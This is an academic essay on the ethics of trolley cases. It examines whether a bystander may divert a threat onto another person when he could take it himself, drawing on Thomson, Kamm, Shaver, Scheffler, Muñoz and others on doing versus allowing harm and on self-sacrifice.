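If a boulder is rolling toward Bob, you may refuse to stop it with your car when stopping it would kill you. But you may not push a boulder toward Bob to save your own life. Woollard uses this pair of cases in *Doing and Allowing Harm* to introduce the doctrine of doing and allowing. In both cases either you or Bob will die, but saving your own life justifies only letting him die, not killing him.

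An agent can justify what he does by the losses he would otherwise suffer, as well as by the people he saves. If killing takes more justification than letting die, as the doctrine holds, he must accept larger losses to avoid killing than to avoid letting die. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland give a milder example in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. We generally think that nobody may break another person's arm to keep his own from being broken, but letting the other person's arm break for the same reason seems more acceptable.

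In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland distinguish the required cost, which a person has a duty to bear for some purpose, from the necessary cost, which is what achieving that purpose would take. If the necessary cost is no greater than the required cost, the person must bear it. If it is greater, he has no duty to bear it, and bearing it is more than he must do. The same sacrifice can therefore be a duty for one person and supererogatory for another.

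### The driver and the bystander

Thomson drew this conclusion about trolleys in 2008. She imagined a motorist whose brakes fail with five people on the street ahead. He can steer right and kill one person, or left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he runs the five down, and he can't plausibly say that he merely let them die. According to Kamm, Thomson thinks that a trolley driver with these options has a duty to kill himself and treats the five unjustly if he doesn't. The bystander in Three Options has no such duty, because he would only be letting the five die if he did nothing.

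The driver's duty covers more than steering. Kamm points out that if he could stop the trolley by toppling a rock or setting off a bomb that would hurt nobody, he would have to do so, even though neither is part of his job. She also suggests that he might be allowed to spend his wealth on saving the five even if this seriously deprived his family, while a bystander might not be.

Thomson's claim is less secure if the driver isn't at fault. Kamm imagines a driver who lets the trolley run on because he cannot bring himself to kill someone deliberately, when the five deaths will be due largely to factors beyond his control. She doubts that he treats the five unjustly, any more than he would by refusing to topple the heavy man.

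Kamm is discussing a driver who would have to kill someone else, so her doubt has less force when he would kill only himself. But part of it still applies, because a careful driver whose brakes fail has had bad luck, and so has a bystander who happens to be standing by the switch. Why should the driver have to give his life for the five if the bystander does not? One answer is that the driver chose to operate a heavy vehicle, knowing that brakes sometimes fail, and it is fairer for him to bear that risk than for the people in his path to bear it. This seems right for a motorist driving for pleasure, but it is less convincing for a tram driver, who takes the risk largely for the public's benefit.

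Thomson seems to have thought that fault might matter too. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, notes that Thomson left open whether a faultless driver may toss a coin between himself and the workman. She did not allow the bystander to do this, because it would be unfair to impose a 50% risk of death on someone for an optional rescue. The driver would still have a duty to spare the five, and the coin would decide only whether he or the workman dies in their place. Thomson held that even a driver unwilling to die must turn onto the workman if that is his only alternative to killing five.

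### The cost of enabling harm

In one of Barry and Øverland's cases of enabling harm, a cart is rolling downhill toward a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart injures Bill. Barry and Øverland hold that Sue must sacrifice more to avoid removing the rock than to stop a cart already rolling toward Bill, but much less than to avoid pushing a cart at him.

According to Woollard's *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), Barry and Øverland hold that a person "gives rise to cost" when his location, movements or agency results in harm to someone. On their view, people who do or enable harm normally give rise to cost, and people who merely allow it don't. They also think we can ask more of people who do harm than of people who enable it, because people who do harm have more control over whether they give rise to cost.

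The ranking does not include numbers. Barry and Øverland think that we must bear only a moderate cost to help people in severe need, even when they are right in front of us and nobody else can help. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* adds that responsibilities based on enabling are typically "much more stringent" than those based on allowing.

When Barry and colleagues asked people who should compensate the victim of a harm, people treated a culpable enabler more like someone who had done harm, and an innocent enabler more like someone who had allowed it. This gives some indirect support for treating a faultless driver more leniently. It is indirect because the driver isn't enabling harm, and the question for him is what he must give up before the harm occurs, rather than who should compensate the victim afterwards.

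Woollard finds the category useful but would not put Bob in it when he drives Victor's car out of the boulder's path. She therefore thinks he must bear more to avoid driving away Victor's car than to avoid driving away his own. We can use the ranking to work out how much Bob must bear only once we have decided which of the three things he is doing.

### A scale of costs

Shaver's example of a tiny cost is a blackened toenail, and Kamm's example of a serious one is a broken back. The table lists these two costs and death, for a driver who will otherwise kill five people and for bystanders who could save different numbers of people.

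| Cost to the agent | Driver about to kill five | Bystander who could save one | Bystander who could save five | Bystander who could save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackened toenail | Must accept | Must accept | Must accept | Must accept |
| Broken back | Must accept | Need not | Need not | Probably must |
| Death | Must accept, according to Thomson; doubtful if he is not at fault | Need not | Need not | Disputed |

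The driver and the bystander have the same obligation only when the cost to them is very small. Shaver isn't sure that Thomson would require a bystander to sacrifice even a toenail, but it is hard to believe that anyone may let five people die to save a toenail. Kamm likewise assumes that a bystander must throw a spare life preserver to five drowning people, but she thinks he may keep it and let them drown if he needs it himself.

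A bystander can also owe more because of something he has done. Kamm imagines a bystander who promised to save the five and could do so with very little sacrifice. If he leaves them to die, he may do them an injustice, though he still doesn't kill them.

The last column relies on a remark by the philosopher Daniel Muñoz, who thinks he would have to donate his kidney if it could save 1,000 lives. A broken back is worse than losing a kidney, so his remark supports only "probably". It does show that many people who believe in a prerogative think that saving enough lives can override it.

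If only one pedestrian is in the driver's way and he can swerve over a cliff, running her down to save himself resembles pushing the boulder toward Bob, which suggests that he must swerve. But if neither of them is at fault and one will die whatever happens, many people will feel less sure that he must be the one to die.

### Scheffler's multiplier

Muñoz, in *What we owe to ourselves*, describes the standard explanation of why the bystander may kehis life rather than give it up to save five others. On this view, everyone may treat himself as if he were uniquely important. Scheffler's prerogative is the best-known version. People naturally care about their own lives and projects far more than an impartial observer would, and Scheffler thought morality should take account of this. He therefore lets an agent give his own interests extra weight, in effect multiplying his losses by some number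 *M* before comparing them with the good he could do.

Let *M* be 100. Then the bystander need not die to save five people, but he must die to save 101. If a broken back is a fifth as bad as death, it counts as 20 deaths, so he must accept it to save 21 people. If a blackened toenail is a hundred-thousandth as bad as death, it counts as a thousandth of a death, so he must accept it to save even one person. These results fit the table fairly well.

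The multiplier also helps answer a question that *What We Owe to Ourselves* quotes from John Taurek. If B may keep his arm even though C will die, why isn't a third person who must choose between them allowed to save B's arm rather than C's life? Scheffler can reply that the arm is B's, so only B may give its loss extra weight.

Most people think that saving five lives justifies turning a trolley onto one person. A man alone on the main track could save himself by turning the trolley onto a workman. If his own life counts as 100 lives, he has far more justification than the bystander who saves five, yet few people think he may do it. Kagan made this kind of objection to Scheffler, arguing that a permission based on the agent's losses would let people harm others as well as leave them unaided.

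The obvious repair is to let an agent multiply the weight of his own losses when he declines to help, but not when he wants to justify killing. This is sensible, but it makes the prerogative depend on the doctrine of doing and allowing, and Scheffler doubted in his 1982 book that anyone could justify constraints against harming people. Muñoz also objects that self-interest covers too few cases. For example, it can't explain why someone may decline to do a favour even when he would lose nothing by doing it.

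### Rights against oneself

In *From Rights to Prerogatives*, Muñoz looks for a single source of constraints and prerogatives. An agent may not throw the heavy man onto the track (a constraint), and the man need not throw himself (a prerogative). Muñoz thinks it would be bizarre if these facts were unconnected. Since the man's rights explain why others may not throw him, perhaps they also explain why he need not jump.

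The rights philosophers usually discuss won't do the job:

- A right that other people not interfere with a choice doesn't make the choice permissible. If we all promise not to stop a sect from feeding its children a harmful herb, it is still wrong for the sect to do so.
- The fact that nobody else has a right against an act doesn't make it permissible either. Nobody owns the moon, but Muñoz thinks it would be wrong to dump sludge on it.
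- A right against oneself that one could never give up, which is how Muñoz reads a proposal by Paul Hurley, would forbid the man to jump, when jumping should be optional.

The heavy man has a right not to be thrown in front of trolleys, and Muñoz thinks he holds it against himself as well as against everybody else. He consents and so waives the right if he decides to jump, but otherwise it remains in force and counts against any duty to jump. Muñoz compares him to someone who is asked to donate a spare kidney and answers "But it's mine", much as he might answer "But it's theirs" if he were asked to steal a kidney from a healthy stranger. He isn't claiming in either case that the kidney's owner matters more than the person who needs it.

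Kagan had already discussed an argument of this kind. According to the argument, a person who is willing to make a sacrifice can give himself permission to make it. If he is unwilling, he withholds permission, so it would be wrong for him to impose the sacrifice on himself, and he can't have a duty to do what is wrong. Muñoz accepts the first half of the argument but objects to the second, because the sacrifice should be optional for someone who refuses it, not forbidden.

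Muñoz's view explains why we may decline to do favours even when they would be no burden to us. It also explains why the prerogative doesn't permit killing, since the workman's body doesn't belong to the agent. It explains less well how much a person must give up. My toenail is as much mine as my back is, yet I may have to give up the toenail. Muñoz can say that weightier rights take more to override, but then it matters how bad the loss would be, as Scheffler thought. Many philosophers also deny that anybody can have rights against himself.

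### The case against any prerogative

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In his example, a passer-by should plainly rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if he muddies his clothes. On a strict reading, the principle also applies to the bystander in Three Options. One death is much less bad than five, so it seems he must turn the trolley onto himself.

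Barry and Øverland reply that intuition does not convincingly support so demanding a principle. Muddy clothes are a small cost, and we can agree that one must bear it to save a child drowning in a pond without agreeing that anyone must give up his life or most of what he owns. However, they think that people who repeatedly fail to bear even moderate costs come to owe much more, so their view demands more of the affluent than it first appears to.

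Kagan gives a more theoretical argument in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). Most people who believe in a prerogative agree that there is always some reason to do what would be best, since they think well of the man who jumps. They then have to explain why that reason doesn't require him to jump. If they say that he has a stronger reason to stay alive, jumping seems like a mistake. If his reason to stay alive is weaker, it is unclear why he doesn't have to jump.

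A right that a person can waive offers a solution, because it gives him some control over whether his interest in staying alive prevents a duty from arising. This seems to me the best reason to take Muñoz's odd-sounding proposal seriously.

Kagan also suspects that we resist large sacrifices because we don't picture other people's losses as vividly as our own. He may well be right. But even if a bystander who fully grasped what the five stood to lose would turn the trolley onto himself, that wouldn't show that he had a duty to.

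### Getting out of the way

*Ducking Harm* (1988), by Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen, opens with a joke about two campers who meet a hungry bear. One reaches for his running shoes, and the other points out that nobody can outrun a bear. "I only have to outrun you," the first replies. Boorse and Sorensen ask why a threatened person may dodge a harm that will then strike someone else, but may not use that person as a shield. If a gunman shoots at a woman in a queue, she may jump aside, even though the bullet will kill the man behind her. But she may not pull him in front of her, although the same bullet kills him either way.

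Ducking is an action that removes a barrier, the woman's own body. She therefore seems to do harm on Quinn's test, which would mean that she should stand still and be shot. Woollard's rule gives a more believable result. The barrier belongs to the woman, so she merely allows the man's death by removing it, and she needn't give up her life to prevent that. Barry and Øverland would probably say that she enables his death. They could then ask more of her than of a passer-by who might leap into the bullet's path. For example, if the bullet would only graze her arm, perhaps she should stay where she is.

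The heavy man's case gives another reason to think she may duck. He has no duty to jump in front of the trolley. Suppose he is already standing on the track, with the five behind him. If he stays, he loses his life and saves the five, just as he would by jumping. It is hard to see how merely happening to stand there when the brakes failed could give him a duty to die.

Sending the trolley at someone else is different from withdrawing one's own body. The forum post *The worst trolley problem in the world* describes a trolley that will carry five trapped passengers over a cliff unless it is diverted onto a side track. A man is tied to that track, and only he can reach the lever. The post suggests that he might be a coward if he fails to turn the trolley onto himself, but might be a murderer if it is already coming at him and he sends the five over the cliff. In the second version, he directs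 the trolley into a disaster that the passengers would otherwise have escaped.

### Stopping what one has started

Hanna thinks the man who poisoned the teapot must warn his victim rather than save five strangers if he cannot do both, but he may not drive over anyone to deliver the warning.

These judgments are consistent if having started a harm increases what a person owes his victims without giving him more freedom to harm anybody else. Barry and Øverland say something similar about people who have already done harm. Someone who breaks an innocent person's leg must ordinarily bear a great deal to put things right, and he owes this more to the person he injured than to others who are equally badly off. Kamm also suggests that being about to kill people unjustly can give someone extra obligations without giving him any special permission to kill fewer people instead.

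Suppose the poisoner can reach the drinker in time only by running in front of a car. A stranger who knew about the poison would be allowed to stay on the pavement. But the poisoner put it there on purpose, so it seems he must run. Thomson's overworked surgeon, who gave five patients a harmful chemical by mistake, is a harder case. He may not cut up the healthy young man, but his own organs might save the five. Even if a faultless driver must die to avoid killing five people, it may not follow that the careless surgeon must die too. The driver is still about to kill people, while the surgeon can now only let them die, and on Thomson's own account of Transplant that difference matters.

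Persson describes a case in which the harm hasn't started yet. A woman feels a spasm coming on in her trigger finger, and unless she represses it, the gun will go off and kill Vic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, letting the spasm happen is perhaps best described as letting herself kill unintentionally. Persson thinks it can make no moral difference whether the twitch comes from inside or outside her body. If he is right, she owes Vic no more than a passer-by would owe him if the wind were about to move the trigger.

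Suppose that she can repress the spasm only by breaking her hand. Barry and Øverland's idea of giving rise to cost counts against Persson here, because her own movement will kill Vic. But much seems to depend on why she is holding the gun. If somebody strapped it to her hand while she was asleep, she is in much the same position as the passer-by. If she was waving it around for fun, breaking her hand isn't much to ask of her.

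## Making someone else pay a cost one could pay oneself

Thomson's 2008 argument against turning the trolley in Bystander starts from Three Options, where she thought a bystander who would rather live may not save the five by killing the workman. Cahn's *Exploring Ethics* (2020) reprints an abridged version of her paper.

Thomson got the conclusion from Alexander Friedman, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his 2002 thesis, Friedman examined the most interesting solutions to the trolley problem and found that none worked. He thought they failed because philosophers were trying to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley, when in fact he may not. Thomson found this unsettling and set out to see whether she could support it.

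### From three options to two

Thomson imagines the bystander in Three Options reasoning that he wants to save the five and could do it by killing himself, but would prefer not to die today, so he will kill the workman instead. She asks "How dare he", since the workman doesn't feel like dying today either. She compares him to someone who is asked to give to Oxfam and can afford to, but steals another person's money to send because he doesn't feel like parting with his own. The bystander behaves worse than the thief because he kills someone.

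Thomson then returns to the ordinary switch case, where the bystander also wants to save the five. He checks whether the switch could send the trolley onto him. If it could, he would leave it alone and let the five die. He finds that it can't and considers himself lucky, because he thinks he may now turn the trolley onto the workman. Thomson thinks this reasoning is plainly bad, since the bystander is no more willing to die to save the five than he was before he checked the switch.

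Her argument can be set out in eight steps:

1. A person must not kill someone to save five others if he can save them by killing himself instead.
2. The bystander in Three Options must therefore not turn the trolley onto the workman.
3. A person may let five others die if his only permissible way of saving them is to kill himself.
4. The bystander in Three Options may therefore do nothing.
5. The bystander in the ordinary case can't turn the trolley onto himself, but he wouldn't do so if he could.
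6. Someone who wouldn't pay for his own good deed if he could cannot decently regard himself as entitled to make another person pay for it.
7. If he cannot decently regard himself as entitled to do something, he must not do it.
8. The bystander in the ordinary case must therefore not turn the trolley.

Thomson meant the principles in steps 1 and 3 to hold only if other things are equal. Her point doesn't depend on the second spur. Kamm notes that one could begin with a bystander who may leave the switch alone because throwing it would break his back. How, then, can he decently throw a switch that spares his back but kills somebody else?

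### The bystander who would have died

Steps 5 to 8 don't apply to a bystander who would have turned the trolley onto himself. If anything, as Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, observes, they suggest that he may kill the workman. Thomson needed a separate argument for him, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A generous bystander isn't entitled to assume that the workman is equally generous.
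2. If the workman would refuse to die for the five, he would do nothing wrong, because nobody has a duty to make such a sacrifice.
3. By turning the trolley, the bystander would impose on the workman a death that he hasn't accepted and has no duty to accept.
4. The bystander may let the five die.
5. He must therefore let them die.

The first argument is about the bystander's character, and the second is about the workman's consent. On the first argument alone, two people could throw the same switch and kill the same workman, but only the one who would not have sacrificed himself would act wrongly. The other would also have to be right that he would have died for five strangers. Di Nucci suggests that he might need good grounds for believing this, and that introspection may not provide them.

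Thomson also remarked that being ready to die for five strangers, just because five is more than one, would be a serious moral defect. She would not be proud of her children if they valued their lives so little. She didn't rest her argument on this remark, but Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, thinks she should have. If dying for strangers has no moral value, he argues, a person who does it can justify it only by his freedom to do as he likes with his own life, and that freedom doesn't extend to the workman's. The argument then doesn't depend on the workman's consent, but it requires us to deny that the man who jumps from the footbridge does anything morally valuable. Even if he values his own life too little, five people are alive because of him, which seems to be a reason in favour of what he did.

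Peter Unger had already drawn a different conclusion from a similar case. As Kamm describes his *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Unger held that a bystander may turn a trolley from six people onto three, but that if he would do that, he should turn it onto one person instead, even if he is that person. Unger and Thomson both object to people who would do to others what they wouldn't do to themselves. But someone can avoid this fault either by being willing to kill himself as well as the workman or by refusing to kill either, so consistency doesn't by itself require him to leave the switch alone.

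### Stealing for charity

FitzPatrick replied to Thomson in 2009, more than a decade before he proposed his own solution. According to Shaver, FitzPatrick objects that cases like the Oxfam theft show nothing about harming someone as a side effect of diverting a threat. The cases do differ in this respect, since the thief needs his victim's money, whereas the bystander doesn't need the workman. Shaver replies on Thomson's behalf that she doesn't need the comparison, because she starts from our agreement about Three Options itself.

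Thomson could also choose a better comparison. Suppose a flood is about to ruin five farms, and a farmer who lives nearby can divert it onto his own land or onto a neighbour's. Ruining the neighbour's land would be only a side effect of saving the farms, but it would still be shabby of him to do that to spare his own. This supports Thomson's view of Three Options, but it gives less support to her view of the ordinary case. If the water can't reach the farmer's land at all, it isn't obvious that he must let it ruin five farms merely because he would have spared his own land if it could.

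FitzPatrick also objects to Thomson's view of what it takes to respect someone as an equal. Thomson seems to assume that the bystander must be willing to sacrifice himself for the same purpose if he could. FitzPatrick thinks it is enough for the bystander to recognize that the workman would have an equal right to sacrifice him if their positions were reversed. A bystander can recognize this without being willing to sacrifice himself.

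Di Nucci calls this the "Law of the Jungle", because it lets whoever reaches the switch first take advantage of their luck. He also finds it incoherent. If I must recognize your right to kill me, it seems I shouldn't resist when you try, which is an odd requirement.

Kamm's view of resistance removes the second difficulty. She thinks the workman may send the trolley back if he can, even though the bystander was permitted to send it. The bystander can therefore accept that the workman might rightly have killed him, without promising that he wouldn't have resisted. The complaint about luck has some force in Three Options, where the man at the switch spares himself by killing the workman. In the ordinary case the trolley doesn't threaten him, so he gains nothing from where he stands. FitzPatrick's condition seems a reasonable account of equality in the ordinary case, which is the one where Thomson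 needed her argument to succeed.

### Being entitled and being permitted

Shaver argues against step 7. Suppose a bystander is so selfish that he wouldn't accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. By Thomson's reasoning, he can't decently regard himself as entitled to blacken someone else's toenail to save them. But Shaver thinks the bystander is required to do so if it is the only way to save them.

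In another of Shaver's examples, a president who dodged the draft as a young man must decide whether to introduce one. Whether he should depends on matters such as whether the gain in military strength justifies the loss of liberty. His past has no bearing on that, though it may leave him unable to decently regard himself as entitled to send others to serve. Thomson herself held elsewhere that people with bad characters can do the right thing. She had also argued, against the doctrine of double effect, that what an agent intends doesn't affect whether he may act. It would then be strange if what he would have been willing to do in some other situation affected it.

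Thomson could reply that the toenail and draft cases are special. The selfish bystander has a duty to give up his toenail, and the president presumably did wrong by dodging the draft, but the bystander at the switch does nothing wrong by wanting to live. This is a real difference, but steps 5 to 7 don't depend on it. They infer what the bystander may not impose on someone else from what he would refuse to bear himself, so they would lead to the same result whether or not his refusal was wrong.

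Thomson could say instead that the bystander's unwillingness to sacrifice himself is itself a reason for him not to turn the trolley. That reason would have to be stronger than the reason to prevent five deaths, and Shaver doubts that anyone's consistency matters that much. He adds that an unwilling bystander might look for someone better to take over. If the woman behind him would gladly have turned the trolley onto herself, the first argument does not rule out her turning it onto the workman. Thomson would have to rely on the workman's lack of consent to rule out both of them turning it.

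Kamm makes a related point with a case in which five people are drowning, and a bystander and the man beside him each have a spare life preserver but are unwilling to give it up. If the bystander throws the other man's preserver and keeps his own, he may be behaving indecently, but Kamm doesn't think this is forbidden, since both men ought to have been willing to give up their spares. She compares this with taking money from rich people to save lives. Perhaps the richest should pay first. But if it is permissible to take a small sum from the less rich when nobody else can pay, doing so need not become wrong merely because someone has improperly excused the richest from paying.

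### Taking away an option

Thomson's argument also assumes that an act that is wrong when there are three options is still wrong when there are only two. Kamm observes that this is often false. For example, you may kill a murderer if that is the only way to stop the murder, but not if you could stop it by shooting him in the leg.

Thomson could answer that having the shot at the leg available matters because you would actually take it. The bystander, by contrast, would permissibly decline to turn the trolley onto himself, so it is hard to see why losing an option he was never going to use should make anything else permissible for him.

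Kamm thinks that an option can affect what is permissible even if nobody takes it. When someone must choose between harming himself and harming another person, he may have to treat the other as he treats himself, although he has no such duty when he isn't one of the people who could be harmed. If so, one could agree with Thomson about Three Options and still think that the ordinary bystander may turn the trolley.

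Practical Ethics' *How morality might ask less of scrooges and more of kinder folks* (2015) gives a clearer example. You can pull a lever to help a boy called Tiny Tim, but doing so will cause you intense pain. A second lever would cause you the same pain and do him much more good, because he would keep the use of both arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, since the pain is so bad, and permissible to pull the better lever. But it seems wrong to pull the worse one, because you could do much more for the boy without suffering any more pain. Pulling the worse lever would not be wrong if it were the only one. The availability of the better lever makes this difference even though you may be quite unwilling to pull it.

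This shows that Thomson can't simply carry her verdict over from three options to two. The reason she gave for doing so, that the bystander's attitude is the same in both cases, depends on step 7. Kamm herself doesn't think the bystander needs the extra freedom. She thinks he may turn the trolley onto the workman even in Three Options.

### Imposing a cost and demanding a sacrifice

It would be outrageous for the bystander to tell the workman that he ought to volunteer, or to blame him for not volunteering, while refusing to do so himself. Kamm agrees that people who won't make a sacrifice generally have no standing to demand it of others. But a bystander who turns the trolley imposes a loss on the workman, which may be wrong but is different from asking him to make a sacrifice.

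Kamm gives several examples of people who may impose costs that they wouldn't accept voluntarily and don't have to:

- A government may draft soldiers even if none of its members would enlist.
- A witness may give evidence that convicts someone, though she wouldn't testify against herself.
- Someone raising money for a cause may compete with a rival until the rival goes out of business, though she wouldn't close her own business for the same cause.
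- A bystander may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill one person, though he wouldn't put the shield there if the trolley would bounce toward him.

Thomson has answers to the first three. Citizens may have a duty to serve when called on, the person convicted may deserve the punishment, and anyone who opens a business accepts the risk of competition. The shield is harder for her to answer, because the person it endangers has done nothing to incur the danger and has no duty to bear it. She could say that the shield kills him, so the bystander may not use it. That would be consistent, but it would leave people much less free to protect others than we normally suppose.

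Kamm also thinks that Thomson's argument would forbid too much in cases where nobody kills anyone. I may keep a life preserver that I need myself, even if five other people will drown without it. Suppose instead that I am safe on shore with a preserver I don't need, and can throw it either to those five or to one other person. I may throw it to the five, even though the one will then drown. He doesn't want to die for them, and I wouldn't have died for them either. If it is wrong to make someone else pay a cost that one would permissibly refuse to pay oneself, then I have done wrong, which is absurd.

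Thomson would surely reply that I only let the one drown, whereas the bystander at the switch kills. The principle in step 1 mentions only killing, so the drowning case doesn't contradict it. But her explanation of the principle is more general: a person who wants to do a good deed must make the sacrifice himself if he can. The drowning case shows that this explanation is too broad, and that the principle must rest mostly on the difference between killing and letting die. The case counts against the second argument in the same way, because the one who drowns hasn't consented and had no duty to consent.

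FitzPatrick and Shaver have a simpler objection to Thomson's appeal to consent. Everyone who thinks the bystander may turn the trolley already knew that the workman doesn't consent. FitzPatrick says they regard this as a special case in which consent isn't necessary, so Thomson begs the question by appealing to the lack of it. Shaver adds that the five lose their lives too if the bystander does nothing, and that most people think this is worse. He is also disappointed that Thomson's argument makes no use of Three Options.

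*Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* goes further and denies that the bystander violates anyone's autonomy, whichever way he decides. The workman, unlike the heavy man on the footbridge, cannot decide for himself where the trolley goes. This weakens the suggestion that the bystander has taken over the workman's decision, but the workman can still object to being killed. Thomson could also say that killing people normally requires their consent, so those who make an exception for trolleys must justify it. Friedman's survey of failed solutions would then count in Thomson's favour, because it suggests that nobody has explained the exception.

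### The second-best act and the coin

Shaver thinks it plausible to rank the three acts in Three Options, from best to worst, as turning the trolley onto oneself, turning it onto the workman, and doing nothing. If the bystander uses his permission not to do the best act, one would expect that he should do the second best. Thomson instead permits the best and the worst but forbids the second best.

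The case of Tiny Tim shows that this pattern isn't absurd, because there too the middle act is the wrong one. But it is wrong there because pulling the better lever requires no more sacrifice from you than pulling the worse one. That reason doesn't apply to the trolley, where the bystander can avoid killing the workman only by dying himself or by letting the five die. If turning the trolley onto the workman is wrong, it must be because of what the bystander does to the workman.

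Shaver imagines that the bystander is too frightened to turn the trolley onto himself. If he then turns it onto the workman, people may think even less of him, but Shaver believes they should think far worse of him if he lets five people die as well as being a coward. This will convince people who already think killing the workman is better than doing nothing, but Thomson would deny that it is. She would say that a frightened man who leaves the switch alone has merely failed to be a hero, whereas one who kills the workman has made someone else die because he was too frightened to die himself.

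A referee for Shaver's paper suggested, as a compromise, that the bystander toss a coin to decide between himself and the workman, which would at least treat them as equals. Thomson thought the toss unfair to the workman because the rescue is optional. Shaver replies that we need to know more about how fairness is connected with optional acts. If fairness requires only that equals be treated equally, the case for a toss is stronger between the bystander and the workman, who are both innocent and in the same moral position, than between a driver and the workman.

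Tossing a coin doesn't settle much. A bystander who may refuse to die for the five may presumably also refuse an even chance of dying for them, which leaves open what he may do to the workman. The workman hasn't agreed to the toss, so anyone who accepts it must already believe that the bystander may endanger the workman without his consent; the coin only makes doing so fairer. Thomson has to hold that a toss in which one person will die is worse than standing by while five die.

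### What the workman owes

The toenail case suggests a different principle, which Shaver labels (P) and which ignores what the bystander is willing to do. According to (P), I may make someone else bear a cost if I would have been required to bear it myself, but not if my bearing it would have been supererogatory. This gives the results Thomson wants. I may blacken someone else's toenail because I would have been required to give up my own, but I may not kill the workman because I would not have been required to die.

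Shaver doubts (P) because we are surer that the bystander may turn the trolley than that (P) is true, and because it is hard to see why (P) would be true. Scheffler's multiplier may explain why I don't have to die for the five, but it can't explain why I must spare the workman. Muñoz's view explains this better, because the workman has rights over his body too.

There is also a clear counterexample to (P). Because he is guilty, the man who poisoned the teapot may have to give up his own life, if necessary, to save the people about to drink from it. (P) would then allow him to make someone else bear the same loss, by driving over the person lying unconscious on the mountain path. But his guilt is no reason for a stranger to bear that loss.

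(P) goes wrong because it concerns the duties of the wrong person. We should ask what the person who will suffer the loss would have to accept. Fischer reads Thomson this way and takes her central insight to be that nobody may force another person to go beyond his moral obligations. Since the workman would have no duty to turn the trolley onto himself, nobody else may turn it onto him. The stranger on the path likewise has no duty to die for the poisoner's victims. The principle still permits the bystander to blacken a toenail, because anyone would have to accept that injury to save five lives.

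Victor Tadros also thinks it matters what victims owe. As Walen explains in *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Tadros defends a means principle, on which it is nearly always impermissible to use another person as a means. One exception is for people who already have a duty to bear the harm, which is how he justifies punishing offenders. So whether someone may use the heavy man to stop a trolley depends partly on whether he already has a duty to bear that harm. But Tadros understands using someone as planning for them to serve as a tool, and the bystander has no such plan for the workman. The means principle therefore doesn't forbid the bystander to throw the switch.

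Øverland's *Moral Obstacles* (2014), which Walen discusses as another account of why something like the means principle is correct, tends to count against Thomson. Øverland thought that people can owe more when their presence blocks a rescue. The workman's presence does this, because the bystander could save the five without hesitation if the spur were empty, but the heavy man's does not, because nobody could save the five without him. This separates the two cases neatly, but it is hard to believe that a man has to give up his life because he happens to be on the spur. Øverland's idea is more convincing for smaller losses.

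Smaller losses also raise a problem for Fischer's version of the argument. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Trolley Non-Problem?* (2012) agrees with Thomson that the bystander may not kill the workman, but asks whether the bystander could let the trolley run over the workman's toe or his iPod, and at what point imposing a loss on him becomes wrong. On Fischer's version, it becomes wrong when the loss is more than the workman would have a duty to bear. Suppose the trolley would break his back without killing him. If he has no duty to accept that for five strangers, the bystander must let the five die to spare him a broken back. Many people who feel uneasy about killing the workman will find this too strict.

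### The best version of the argument

The version based on what the workman owes is still the strongest. It doesn't depend on how brave the bystander is or how well he knows himself, and it explains why the bystander may impose small costs. It is also close to Thomson's second argument, so Shaver is right that Three Options isn't strictly needed. Three Options is useful mainly because it leads the bystander to imagine himself in the workman's position, where he can see that nobody could demand his life.

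This version works only if Thomson limits it to cases in which the agent would otherwise merely let people die. The workman in Driver has no more duty to die than the workman in Bystander, yet Thomson thinks that the driver must turn. According to Kamm, she would even have given up her reasoning about the bystander if it implied that the driver was not permitted to turn. She can defend the limit by pointing out that a driver who doesn't turn will kill five people who also have no duty to die. Her argument then relies on the doctrine of doing and allowing, as she intended, and is open to any doubts about that doctrine.

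She also needs a reason to trust the principle more than the common verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley. Kamm, who rejects Thomson's conclusion, describes a case that may provide the best one. A trolley is heading toward eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block his only path to five other people who will die without his help. Kamm believes that he should turn it right. But then he lets five people die rather than kill one. If that is correct, how can he be permitted to kill one rather than let five die in the ordinary case?

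Kamm grants that it matters that a blocked path only stops a rescue, whereas a trolley kills the people it hits, but she doesn't think this is the whole answer. She changes the case so that a right turn will disconnect a machine that belongs to the bystander and is keeping the five alive. She thinks he should still turn right, although the trolley now causes their deaths.

Kamm's own explanation is that these five depend on help that the bystander is free to withdraw, so they have no complaint if his trolley cuts it off. The five in the ordinary case do have a complaint about being run over, which justifies turning the trolley away from them, even though the bystander has no duty to turn it. Kamm admits that "complaint" must have a broad sense here, because the wind might have set the trolley moving, leaving the five with nobody to complain about. She says only that they would not be receiving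 rightful treatment.

Kamm offers this explanation tentatively, and it is not easy to accept. If the wind is to blame, it is unclear what makes the treatment of the five wrongful, other than that they are about to die, which is also true of the five on the machine. Thomson could say that the bystander should spare the one in both cases for the same reason. That is simpler than Kamm's explanation, but it requires us to believe that the bystander must leave the switch alone while the trolley runs down five people.

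## Why one may do to oneself what one may not do to another

The heavy man dies in the same way, and saves the same five people, whether he jumps from the footbridge or someone pushes him, so comparing the two cases helps test explanations of why the push is wrong. If the push is wrong because of the kind of act it is, such as killing an innocent man or using a body to stop a trolley, then jumping should be wrong too. But jumping need not be wrong if the problem with the push is that it overrides the heavy man's say about his own life. Ordinary judgments favour this second explanation. Using dilemmas like the switch case, Bahník, Efendic and Vranka (2021), in *Sacrificing Oneself or Another*, found that people less often call it wrong to sacrifice oneself than to sacrifice someone else.

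The man who jumps differs from the man who gets pushed in two ways: he acts on himself, and he is willing. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, in *Wronging Oneself*, warn against drawing conclusions from pairs like this. If you were severely allergic to lavender oil, I would wrong you by spraying it near you, but I wouldn't wrong myself by spraying it when I am alone and have no allergy. The allergy explains this difference, so the pair doesn't show that oneself and other people differ morally. To show that, we need two cases that are alike in every other relevant respect.

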